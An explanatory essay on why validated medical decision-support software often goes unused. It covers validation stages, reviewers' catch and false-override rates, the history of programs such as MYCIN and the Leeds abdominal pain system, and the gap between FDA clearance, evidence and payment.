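# Why validated medical AI goes unused, and what that shows about human oversight of AI

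## Background: what decision support is and how to tell whether a human is reviewing it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning or a risk estimate about a particular patient. A textbook chapter, *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003), describes a simple case in which a doctor orders a blood transfusion on the hospital's computer. The software compares the order with the patient's level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The level is too high to justify a transfusion, so the software displays a message. The doctor can still order the blood, but must first enter a reason, such as active bleeding.

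When a doctor overrules the message by typing "bleeding", the hospital's logs don't show whether the patient really is bleeding. If so, the doctor is right to overrule it, because the doctor has information the software lacks. But if the doctor ordered the blood out of habit and typed "bleeding" only to clear the screen, the doctor has ignored good advice.

Other tools check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or mark suspicious areas on a scan. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* separates assistive tools, which leave a person some part in the decision, from autonomous ones, which work without a person. Most are assistive and put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must see or approve the output before it takes effect. Such programs have matched or beaten doctors on tests for fifty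 years, but throughout that time many have gone unused, or clinicians have ignored them or clicked through them. Regulators rely on the human reviewer as a safeguard, in medicine and many other fields. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has warned that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself produce better outcomes. Whether it does depends on how the person responds to the machine's right answers as well as its wrong ones, and both responses can be measured.

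### From a good test result to a better outcome

A tool has to pass through six stages to help a patient. Researchers validate it by showing in a study that it performs well. A hospital buys it. Engineers install it and connect it to the hospital's records. A clinician opens it, or at least reads its output on the screen. The clinician acts differently because of it. Finally, that different action changes the patient's outcome.

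The health informatics researcher Coiera (2019) wrote in *The Last Mile* that success at an early stage is necessary but nowhere near sufficient. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records*, a review of shared patient records, describes a similar chain, in which each step depends on the one before and the odds of getting through vary with the place and the system. Those odds multiply, so a tool can affect the care of few patients even when no single step has an alarming failure rate. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of hospitals buy a tool, 80% of the buyers get it working, their clinicians open it for 70% of the patients it suits, and they act on what they read 60% of the time. The tool then affects the care of about 17% of the patients it could have helped.

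The last stage can fail even when the earlier stages succeed. Coiera's example is software that detects thyroid cancer on scans as well as people do, or better. Doctors already overdiagnose and overtreat thyroid cancer, so few patients need a more accurate detector. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, add that correct advice can cause harm if it sends more patients to specialists than the specialists can see.

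### What "validated" can mean

Researchers use the word "validation" for four different kinds of study. In the cheapest, which doesn't require a clinician to take part, they run the tool on past records whose answers they already know. According to a 2026 review, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this kind of test can show whether a finished model still works with new patients, hospitals, time periods or equipment.

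In a reader study, clinicians use the tool, but still on stored cases. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked 13 ear doctors, from junior trainees to professors, to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later the same doctors read the same images in a new order, this time seeing the tool's answer. On the main diagnosis, they were wrong in 36% of readings without the tool and 10% with it. The gain is large, but the setting was more like an exam than a clinic. The researchers kept only images on which two experts agreed, and excluded ears that were entirely normal. Every doctor did the unaided round first, so some of the improvement may be practice. The typical reading took three seconds, and no patient's treatment depended on it.

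The next step is live use, which takes two forms. In a silent trial, the tool runs on real patients as they arrive, but nobody sees its output. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends such trials because they expose a model to real conditions without affecting anyone's care. They can show that data arrive late or that the tool would raise far too many alerts, but not that it helps, because nobody can act on its output. *TRIAGE* (2026) contrasts them with interventional studies, in which clinicians see the output and researchers measure what changes. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the first small interventional studies and treats the users and their surroundings as part of what is being tested.

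The fourth kind of study measures patient outcomes, usually by comparing patients whose clinicians had the tool with those whose clinicians did not. Vasey and colleagues observed in 2022 that some algorithms matched experts on stored cases, but few had been shown to benefit patients. Headlines saying that software "outperforms doctors" are nearly always based on the first or second kind of study.

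### Sensitivity, specificity and the worth of a flag

Three numbers describe the accuracy of a tool that answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of its flags that are correct, which is what a busy clinician notices when using the tool.

Most of a tool's flags can be false alarms even when its sensitivity and specificity would look respectable in a journal. If a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are ill, it flags 16 of the ill patients and misses 4. It also flags 98 of the 980 healthy patients. Only 16 of the 114 flags are correct, which is a positive predictive value of 14%.

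The same tool's flags are correct far more often where illness is more common. If 200 of the 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 160 of them and 80 healthy people, so two flags in three are correct. A test set with a high proportion of disease, like the eardrum images, is therefore a poor guide to how often a tool's flags will be wrong on an ordinary ward. A run of false alarms there can cause alert fatigue, the decline in attention that follows too many useless warnings.

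### Two rates for the reviewer

The reviewer needs two numbers as well. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the machine alone is wrong at a rate *e*, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors the reviewer lets through, and the second counts the errors the reviewer creates. Review lowers the total only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

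A reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of 2% is 20 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a correct one. If the machine has a 5% error rate, 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. The reviewer fixes 20 of those but wrongly overturns 19 of the 950 correct outputs. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs therefore leaves only one fewer error, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.9%.

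Now improve the machine until it is wrong only 2% of the time. The reviewer fixes 8 of 20 errors and spoils about 20 of 980 correct outputs, and the error rate *rises* from 2% to about 3.2%. The reviewer is exactly as careful as before. There are simply fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil. With these two rates the balance tips at a machine error rate of about 4.8%. Put another way, the ratio of *c* to *f* has to beat the odds that the machine is right, which are 19 to 1 at a 5% error rate and 49 to 1 at 2%. (The sum assumes that the reviewer's habits stay put as the machine improves, and they may not.)

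*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports counts from which both rates can be calculated for real doctors. In the study, 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can turn cancerous, with and without a tool that highlights suspected tumours and their precursors. The tool was wrong in 154 of 1,034 readings, and the doctors ended up right in 55 of those, a catch rate of 36%. It was right in the other 880, and the doctors ended up wrong in 165 of those, a false-override rate of 19%. Overall, the doctors were wrong 31% of the time without the tool and 26% of the time with it, while the tool alone would have been wrong 15% of the time. A study that reported only the doctors' improvement would count as a success for human and machine together, even though the doctors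 made the tool's answers less accurate overall.

The ear doctors were better reviewers, but they were still less accurate with the tool than the tool was alone. Yi and colleagues' counts imply a catch rate a little above half and a false-override rate of about 8%. Because the tool was wrong on only 5 images in 100, the false overrides added more errors than the catches removed. Some of these overrides did not reflect distrust of the tool. In 33 readings, a doctor had reached the tool's correct answer unaided, then chose a wrong one three months later with the correct answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary inconsistency of a person reading the same image twice.

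The pattern also appears outside medicine. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%.

| Study | Machine alone wrong | Catch rate | False-override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roser and colleagues, gullet videos | 15% | 36% | 19% | 26% |
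| Yi and colleagues, eardrum images | 5% | 51–58% | 8% | 10% |
| Mishra and colleagues, car prices | 25% | 39% | 28% | 36% |

All three experiments used prepared cases, so they don't establish what happens on a ward. But they do show that a catch rate alone is not evidence that review helps.

### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

One of the break-even rule's two simplifying assumptions is that the output is yes or no, so overturning a wrong answer produces the right one. With three or more possible diagnoses, a reviewer can reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so only corrections that end in the right answer should count towards the catch rate.

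The other assumption, that all errors are equally harmful, matters more. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the tool made 102 errors: 98 false alarms and 4 missed patients. Suppose a reviewer looks at all 114 flags, rightly dismisses 49 of the false ones and wrongly dismisses 2 of the 16 true ones. The errors fall to 55, but two more ill people go home untreated. If one missed disease is as bad as 10 false alarms, the total harm, counted in false alarms, still falls from 138 to 109. If it is as bad as 30, the harm rises from 218 to 229. Whether the review helps therefore depends on how serious it is to miss the disease.

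The weighting can also justify a review that fails the simple rule. Suppose a second reviewer rechecks the 886 patients whom the tool cleared, finds 1 of the 4 cancers it missed, and calls back 18 healthy people. If all errors count equally, the recheck adds a net 17. If a missed cancer outweighs 18 false alarms, the recheck was worth doing. A hospital therefore needs separate catch and false-override rates for flags and for all-clears, and some idea of how much harm each kind of mistake does. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list the scans, biopsies, referrals and anxiety that can follow a false alarm.

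### Genuine review, rubber-stamping and blanket rejection

Genuine review distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones, so its catch rate is well above its false-override rate. Rubber-stamping approves nearly everything, which keeps both rates close to zero. Blanket rejection dismisses outputs with little regard to whether they are right, so both rates are high and close together. A reviewer who overturned 30% of outputs at random would catch 30% of the errors, which might look decent on its own, but would also raise a 5% error rate to 32%. Rubber-stamping, by comparison, does no harm beyond taking time and giving false comfort.

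*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, which means a low *c*, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, which means a high *f*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the overseer's job as signal detection, the problem of picking out a real signal among misleading ones. This separates a reviewer's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from their readiness to object. Telling people to be more sceptical makes them object more readily, which raises both *c* and *f*. Only improving their ability to tell good outputs from bad ones widens the gap between the two rates.

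Some published figures look like catch rates but are not. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, four of them medical. When people disagreed with the machine and the machine was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. That figure excludes cases in which the person had made the same mistake as the machine. With those cases included, the catch rate is around 40%. When the machine was right and the person was wrong, people adopted the machine's answer only 34% of the time.

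*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 experiment, found dermatologists even less willing to change their answers. They rejected nearly all advice that conflicted with their own view, keeping a right answer against wrong advice in 86% of cases and giving up a wrong answer for correct advice in 10%.

Deference is also hard to detect when physicians and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave that same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who never saw the suggestions still gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47, and the difference was not statistically significant. The matching errors therefore can't simply be attributed to automation bias, the tendency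 to follow a machine when it is wrong.

### Where the human stands

A reviewer can read a case before, while or after seeing the machine's output, or can only audit a sample of cases. A person who reads first commits to an answer and then sees the output. The output can't influence that first judgment, but the hospital saves no reading time, and figures from Berger and colleagues suggest that people then hold firmly to what they have already decided.

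The ear doctors could see the AI's answer on the screen while they were deciding. This arrangement is quick, but it leaves open whether the person ever forms a view of their own.

When the machine works first, the person receives a finished product to sign. Clinical laboratories have worked this way for decades. The 2003 textbook chapter describes PEIRS, a program that wrote 80 to 100 laboratory reports a day with an accuracy of about 95%, while a pathologist remained responsible for checking and correcting them. The pathologist had to find four or five bad reports each day among some ninety good ones.

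In auditing, a person examines a sample of outputs after they have taken effect. Someone who audits one case in twenty can catch at most about one error in twenty, often after the patient has left. But an auditor can spend an hour on a case that a reviewer would have only seconds to check, and can notice trends across cases. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model in use across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over time as its false positives increased, which a clinician could not have seen from one patient's score.

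## The early programs that matched experts and were not adopted

Sudden abdominal pain is hard to diagnose. An inflamed appendix may burst if doctors wait, but hurrying leads to unnecessary surgery. Around 1970 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds built one of the first decision support programs to help doctors with this choice. Researchers tested it on thousands of patients over the next twenty years, but most hospitals still didn't use it.

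### Abdominal pain in Leeds

A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a structured paper form. Someone then entered the answers into a computer, which listed possible diagnoses with a probability for each. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first machine weighed 4.7 tonnes and could take 20 minutes to make a diagnosis.

The program applied Bayes' rule, which starts from how common each disease is and adjusts for each finding. Among the 304 patients in the first trial, 85 had appendicitis and 149 had pain for which nobody found a serious cause, so the odds of appendicitis against harmless pain were about 0.57 to 1. If, to use made-up figures, 60% of the appendicitis patients and 15% of the others have a certain kind of tenderness, finding it in a patient multiplies the odds by 4, to about 2.3 to 1. A second finding that is three times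 as common in appendicitis raises them to nearly 7 to 1. This method assumes the findings are independent, which they seldom are, and relies on frequencies that may differ at another hospital.

In that first trial, a silent one in 1971, the program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. It recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. Surgeons who always followed the program would have performed six needless operations for suspected appendicitis, while the actual surgeons performed more than twenty.

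The team then extended the trial to 552 patients, and the surgeons themselves improved. The share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, then gradually rose towards its old level after the trial ended. So it was unclear whether doctors needed the program's advice or only the discipline of collecting data for it.

### Separating the computer from the form

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, studied the program in eight British hospitals, comparing 4,075 patients seen before it was introduced with 12,662 seen afterwards. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior, made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half, and fewer appendices burst. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92% of patients, a difference that chance could explain.

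A before-and-after comparison can't separate the computer's effect from that of other changes made at the same time. When the computer arrived, doctors also began filling in the form, and some received regular reports on how often they had been right. In four of the hospitals, the researchers therefore gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Doctors with only the form were right 56.7% of the time, and those with the form and the computer were right 64.8% of the time, which suggests that the computer added about 8 percentage points.

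Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, cite a reanalysis of the same trial that is much less favourable to the computer. In that reanalysis, the form accounted for 14 points of a 27-point improvement after six months, the feedback for 13 and the computer's advice for 1 (the parts exceed the total because of rounding). In a later randomised trial of 5,193 patients, the form alone cut hospital admissions about as much as the computer alone. Doctors with no tool admitted 42.8% of patients, compared with 34.2% to 38.5% in the three groups that had some kind of help. The trial found no clear difference in burst appendices or needless operations. The paper form cost less than 50 pence a sheet, so Liu and colleagues estimated that it was 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer, but they warned that the figure rested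 on one trial.

The program was also much less accurate away from where it was developed. Its accuracy dropped when researchers tried it in Copenhagen, although later versions that used data from several countries did better in new places. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested it on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals and found it less accurate than the doctors. Wong and colleagues describe another Scottish audit, in which the program outperformed all the clinicians at first but fell behind the average resident over 15 years.

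| Test of the Leeds program | Program right | Doctors right |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 92% | 80% (most senior doctor) |
| Adams and colleagues, eight hospitals | 68% | 65% at first, 74% after investigation |
| Sutton, three Scottish hospitals | 48–59% | 65% |
| Scottish audit described by Wong and colleagues | 78%, falling to 55% | stable |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because doctors in routine use tended to skip the program for obvious cases and use it for hard ones. One of the original Leeds researchers recalls that this became more common over time, which would explain part of the 15-year decline. Results also depended on who ran the test. Liu and colleagues found that abdominal pain tools in general did markedly better when their own developers evaluated them.

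Seven health districts in north-west England introduced the program in 1987, and *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* (Clyma and Lancaster, 1993) reports that only two were still using it routinely after a year. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989), a review, concluded that future work should concentrate on the forms and the feedback. A doctor who is right 65% of the time has good reason to ignore a program that is right 55% of the time, unless the doctor can tell which of its answers to trust, so it is hard to say that doctors rejected a program that diagnosed better than they did.

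### MYCIN

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed during the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for serious infections. It used about 450 rules that the team wrote with specialists. One rule was roughly as follows: if the patient has a primary infection of the bloodstream, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*.

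The program applied such rules by backward chaining, starting from the conclusion and working back to the facts it requires. MYCIN collected the rules that could identify the organism and checked their conditions. If a condition depended on where the organism had entered the body and that fact was missing, finding it became a new goal, with its own rules. When no rule could supply the fact, the program prompted the doctor for it.

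The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a measure of how far the evidence should raise belief in the conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, MYCIN combined them as

*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

The second rule closes a fraction *y* of the gap left by the first. If another rule also pointed to *Bacteroides*, with a factor of 0.6, the result would be 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.88. Two weak rules at 0.1 each would give only 0.19. MYCIN ignored anything at or below 0.2, partly to avoid asking the doctor pointless questions, so those two rules alone would not have put an organism on its list.

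The scheme had a weakness that its designers acknowledged in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their 1984 book on the project. Many weak pieces of evidence could add up to near-certainty, so 20 rules at 0.2 each would raise the certainty for any organism to 0.99. The numbers also mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. But their exact values turned out not to matter much, since the program's advice barely changed if a rule's factor was 0.8 instead of 0.7.

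The team evaluated MYCIN three times. For the last evaluation, which Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, they took ten patients with meningitis and collected treatment plans from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patients. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the plans without knowing that any came from a computer. They rated MYCIN's plans acceptable in 52 of 80 judgements (65%), while the figures for the five Stanford specialists ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two judgements, so it's safer to say that it matched the specialists. The evaluation used past records of only ten cases, and the judges disagreed about what good treatment was.

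No ward ever used MYCIN routinely. The team had meant to try it on patients but never did, and stopped developing it in 1978.

### INTERNIST-1 and QMR

At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople built INTERNIST-1, a program meant to cover all of internal medicine. It included more than 500 diseases. For each finding linked to a disease, it stored one score for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and another for how often the disease produces the finding.

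In 1982 they and their colleague Randolph Miller reported a test on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 found 25, the doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for publication found 35. The program's makers said it was not reliable enough for clinical use. It couldn't reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared, and it couldn't explain its conclusions.

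They reworked the same knowledge into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer. A doctor could use it to look up a disease or explore a combination of findings without handing over the entire case. In *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), the health informatics researcher Wyatt welcomed this move away from what its advocates called the "Greek oracle" model, in which the doctor supplies facts and waits for a verdict. He thought programs like MYCIN were patronising to their users.

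QMR gave doctors many irrelevant suggestions to sort through. In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues tested it and three similar programs on 105 hard cases. Depending on the program, the right diagnosis appeared on its list in 52% to 71% of cases, but only 19% to 37% of the suggestions on an average list were relevant. The programs also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but considered worth including. Sorting through such a list is tiresome unless the doctor is stuck and needs ideas.

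### Chest pain and the coronary care unit

Emergency doctors must not send home a patient with chest pain who is having a heart attack, so they fill coronary care beds with people who turn out to be well. In 1984 Michael Pozen and colleagues described a formula that estimated the probability of acute ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle. It used seven items of information and took about 20 seconds on a pocket calculator.

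The formula's developers tested it in live use on 2,320 patients at six New England hospitals. When doctors had the probability of ischaemia, they sent 30% fewer patients without the condition to coronary care, and they didn't miss more of the patients who had it. Unlike MYCIN and INTERNIST-1, the formula had improved real decisions, but it still didn't become routine. Harry Selker, one of the developers, later had the calculation built into the electrocardiograph, the machine that records the heart's electrical activity, so that the probability appeared on the same sheet as the tracing.

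Wyatt describes another chest pain program, in a different emergency department, that hardly improved anything. Patients were held up mainly because the cardiac unit was short of beds, which neither accurate advice nor perfect review of that advice could have fixed. The program's designers had assumed that the cause was slow and inaccurate decisions.

### Programs that doctors did use

A few programs from the same decades did become part of ordinary care, including HELP, the computer system of LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City. HELP held patient records as well as decision rules, so it already had the laboratory results that a doctor would have had to type into MYCIN. By the 1990s it was recommending antibiotics, much as MYCIN had been meant to do.

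Scott Evans and colleagues reported in 1998 on a year of this advice in a 12-bed intensive care unit. They counted 206 cases in which the drug did not suit the organism among 1,136 patients in the two years before the program, and 12 among 545 patients in the year with it. The rate fell from about 18 per 100 patients to about 2. Orders for drugs to which the patient had reported an allergy fell from about 13 per 100 patients to 6.

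Doctors could override the program's advice, and did so at least once for about half of the patients who received such drugs. Patients whose doctors always took the advice had shorter stays and cheaper treatment, but this doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes, because doctors may well have departed from the program most often when the patient was very ill or unusual.

The computer-read electrocardiogram became far more common than HELP. The machine records the tracing and prints a suggested interpretation on it, which a doctor confirms or changes. In 1991 Jos Willems and colleagues compared nine such programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 patients whose diagnoses were known from other evidence. The typical program classified about 70% of the tracings correctly, and the typical cardiologist about 76%. Doctors therefore adopted a tool that was somewhat less accurate than specialists,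 but not one that had matched them. The computer's reading required no extra work, because the patient needed the tracing anyway. Many of the doctors who saw it were also not cardiologists.

The Stanford team's next program, ONCOCIN, was another contrast. It helped cancer doctors follow complicated chemotherapy plans. The team's paper, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, reports that they chose the task partly because doctors in the clinic already had to fill in a chart at each visit. ONCOCIN put that chart on a screen. Completing it took 5 to 7 minutes, and by the end the program had worked out a recommended dose. The doctors became even keener when it began to print their progress notes, which saved them from dictating.

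ONCOCIN also annoyed doctors at first, because it required a reason for even trivial changes of dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. The team then set a range within which the program accepted the doctor's figure without comment. The clinic had been using ONCOCIN since 1981, though for a limited number of patients and with a member of the research team there to help.

### Which explanations hold up

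The best-documented reason doctors did not adopt MYCIN is the extra work it required. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many of them about laboratory results that were already on another computer at Stanford. When the shared machine was busy, a consultation could have lasted between 30 minutes and an hour. The Leeds program was faster, but Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, estimates that even the desktop version took five minutes per patient. For a doctor seeing 15 to 20 patients a day, that is 75 to 100 minutes a day.

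Electronic records have removed much of this burden, though hospitals still have to connect each new tool to them. The records help more with MYCIN's problem than with de Dombal's, because a computer can fetch a blood count but a person still has to press on the patient's abdomen and record where it hurts.

Poor fit with doctors' daily routines is a separate explanation, and it remains more relevant today. MYCIN would have added a task to the doctor's day even on a fast computer, whereas ONCOCIN replaced an existing chore and the electrocardiogram reading arrived on paper the doctor was about to look at. Fit may not be the only reason for the difference, because ONCOCIN also had oncologists among its designers and written treatment plans to work from. But the chest pain formula took only 20 seconds to use, and its developers still found it worthwhile to move the result onto the electrocardiogram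 tracing. Electronic records make it possible to put results where doctors are already looking, but some programs still require them to open a separate window.

The MYCIN team thought explanations were very important. Doctors could ask the program why it needed a fact, and it would display the rule it was trying to apply. When the team surveyed physicians, the physicians rated the ability to explain advice as the most important requirement. But the survey measured their opinions, not which programs they used. MYCIN could explain its advice and stayed in the laboratory, while electrocardiographs that offered little reasoning came into wide use. MYCIN's explanations were narrow, since a rule often made little sense out of context. Better ones might have won over some doctors, but a lack of explanation can't be the reason the program wasn't adopted.

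MYCIN also went unused for reasons that had little to do with doctors. Its medical experts were leaving Stanford, funders would pay for the computer science but not the medicine, and the researchers had become more interested in building something new. Within five years, new antibiotics had made MYCIN's knowledge out of date. Electronic records don't solve that problem, since somebody still has to pay to update the knowledge.

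The claim that fear of lawsuits kept MYCIN out of hospitals is common in later accounts, but it seems to have been added in the retelling. The team did not include it in their own list of reasons, and no doctor had the chance to refuse MYCIN on legal grounds, because nobody offered it for routine use. Their book does mention liability elsewhere, but as a reason to design programs that explain their advice, since a physician who prescribes without understanding the alternatives may be negligent. Adams and colleagues do not report legal worries from their survey of users either; the main complaint was about time. Doctors may have had legal fears that nobody recorded, and negligence law matters to clinicians who use such tools today.

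Outright hostility among doctors looks rare, although their dislike of being told what to do by a machine is also commonly blamed for programs going unused. The 76 doctors who answered the survey by Adams and colleagues may have been friendlier to the program than most, since they volunteered their answers after working with it for months. Even so, only four disapproved of it on principle, and nearly all wanted it to be more widely available.

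Doctors' confidence in their own judgment may better explain why they didn't use the programs. The MYCIN team suspected that most physicians were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, even though studies showed frequent mistakes. Hasman describes an experiment in which emergency department residents rated their confidence before consulting a program about fractures. They were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct. A doctor who feels that sure sees no reason to ask a program for a second opinion, however fast it is.

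### Advice on treatment did better than advice on diagnosis

If confident doctors don't ask for help with diagnosis, programs that advise on other matters should have more effect. In 1998 Dereck Hunt and colleagues reviewed 68 controlled trials of computerised decision support. In Wyatt's summary of the review, 33 of 45 trials of advice on treatment or preventive care found clear improvements in practice, but only 1 of 5 trials of advice on diagnosis did. The 45 trials do not include 15 on calculating drug doses, 9 of which found a benefit.

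Five trials are too few to justify dismissing diagnostic advice, and counting successes ignores how large each one was. But the gap is consistent with what doctors say they need. When researchers gave physicians online access to the medical literature, 41% of their searches concerned the choice of treatment and only 6% concerned diagnosis. The programs also worked differently. A vaccination reminder appears without anyone asking for it, and the doctor can act on it at once. To use a program like INTERNIST-1, a doctor had to have doubts and time to spare, and then got back a list of possibilities to investigate.

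Only 14 of the 68 trials looked at patient outcomes, and 6 of those found an improvement.

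## From regulatory clearance to daily use: evidence, payment and installation

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs. Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, counted 1,430 authorisations of AI devices up to the end of 2025. The FDA granted 331 of these in 2025, compared with an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, put the total at about 1,600 by September 2026. After authorisation, a hospital still has to buy the tool, someone has to pay for its use, and engineers have to connect it to the hospital's systems. Many tools stall at one of these stages, before any clinician can accept or reject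 their advice.

### What clearance shows

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For example, a company whose software marks possible tumours on chest scans can show that it is about as safe and accurate as an earlier program that does the same job, without having to run a trial with patients. The earlier program may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so a gap in the evidence can carry over from one product to the next.

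The FDA also has stricter routes. A device with no earlier device to compare it to goes through the De Novo route, where the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. (Their total may be lower than Golshani and Joseph's because they removed duplicates.) They found registered trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%. Twelve devices had results on the trial register, and three had trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry on daily life. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another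 indirect measure of health, and a quarter had fewer than 100 participants. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

The researchers found three outcome trials, but there may be others. They identified trials mainly by following links from the FDA's summaries to one American register, so they could easily have missed trials that began after clearance or that appear on another country's register. They also did not compare these devices with ordinary medical devices, many of which reach the market by the same route with equally little evidence. Still, even if they missed nine out of ten outcome trials, about 98% of the devices would have none.

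Cajas Ordóñez told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that "clearance is the beginning of due diligence, not the end" (*Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*). He suggested that buyers ask for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and ask whether its patients resembled their own and whom it excluded. For example, 42% of the heart device trials excluded pregnant women.

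### Whether leaving a tool unused is reasonable

A hospital that doesn't buy a cleared tool may be making a sensible decision. Clearance shows that the tool resembles an older one, and a reader study shows how it performs in exam-like conditions. Neither establishes whether the hospital's own patients will be better off, but the hospital will certainly have to pay for installation and deal with false alarms. Some devices also turn out to be faulty. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 cleared AI devices in which 6% were recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance.

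Buyers have also been disappointed before. The FDA approved software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms in the early 2000s, after studies suggested that it could improve detection by up to 20%. Later research found no tangible benefit to women, according to *Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). Clinicians remain wary, and *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024), a review of 31 recent papers, found that the people who would use or manage AI tools wanted strong evidence and a good fit with existing work. On this view, developers who want hospitals to use their tools should run better trials.

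Good trials have often failed to produce quick adoption. The chest pain formula of 1984 improved real decisions but didn't become routine. In 2018 the FDA authorised LumineticsCore, an autonomous tool that photographs the back of the eye and detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can blind people with diabetes. The tool had been tested in a trial with 900 patients in ordinary primary care clinics. More than 30 million Americans have diabetes, but five years later Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 insurance claims for this kind of eye test in a database covering roughly 40% of all US claims. Other tools have also been tested in strong trials, including a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography with about 106,000 women.

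Meanwhile, tools with weak evidence have spread widely, including the old mammography software and a sepsis model from the medical records company Epic. Hospitals across the United States used the sepsis model because it came with their records system. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients.

Limited evidence is therefore a good reason not to use most cleared tools, but it doesn't explain which ones hospitals do use. Better trials would help a careful buyer choose a tool, but the hospital would still have to pay for it and install it.

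### Who pays

American doctors and hospitals get paid by sending insurers claims that list each service by a billing code. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains these codes, called Current Procedural Terminology. A service without a suitable code is hard to charge for. If a radiologist uses software that has no code, the fee for reading the scan generally stays the same, and the hospital has to find the money for the software elsewhere.

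A new technology often starts with a temporary code, meant mainly to collect data on how much doctors use the technology. After five years the AMA reviews the code and may replace it with a permanent one. Insurers may not pay for a new tool until many doctors use it, but few doctors will use it until insurers pay.

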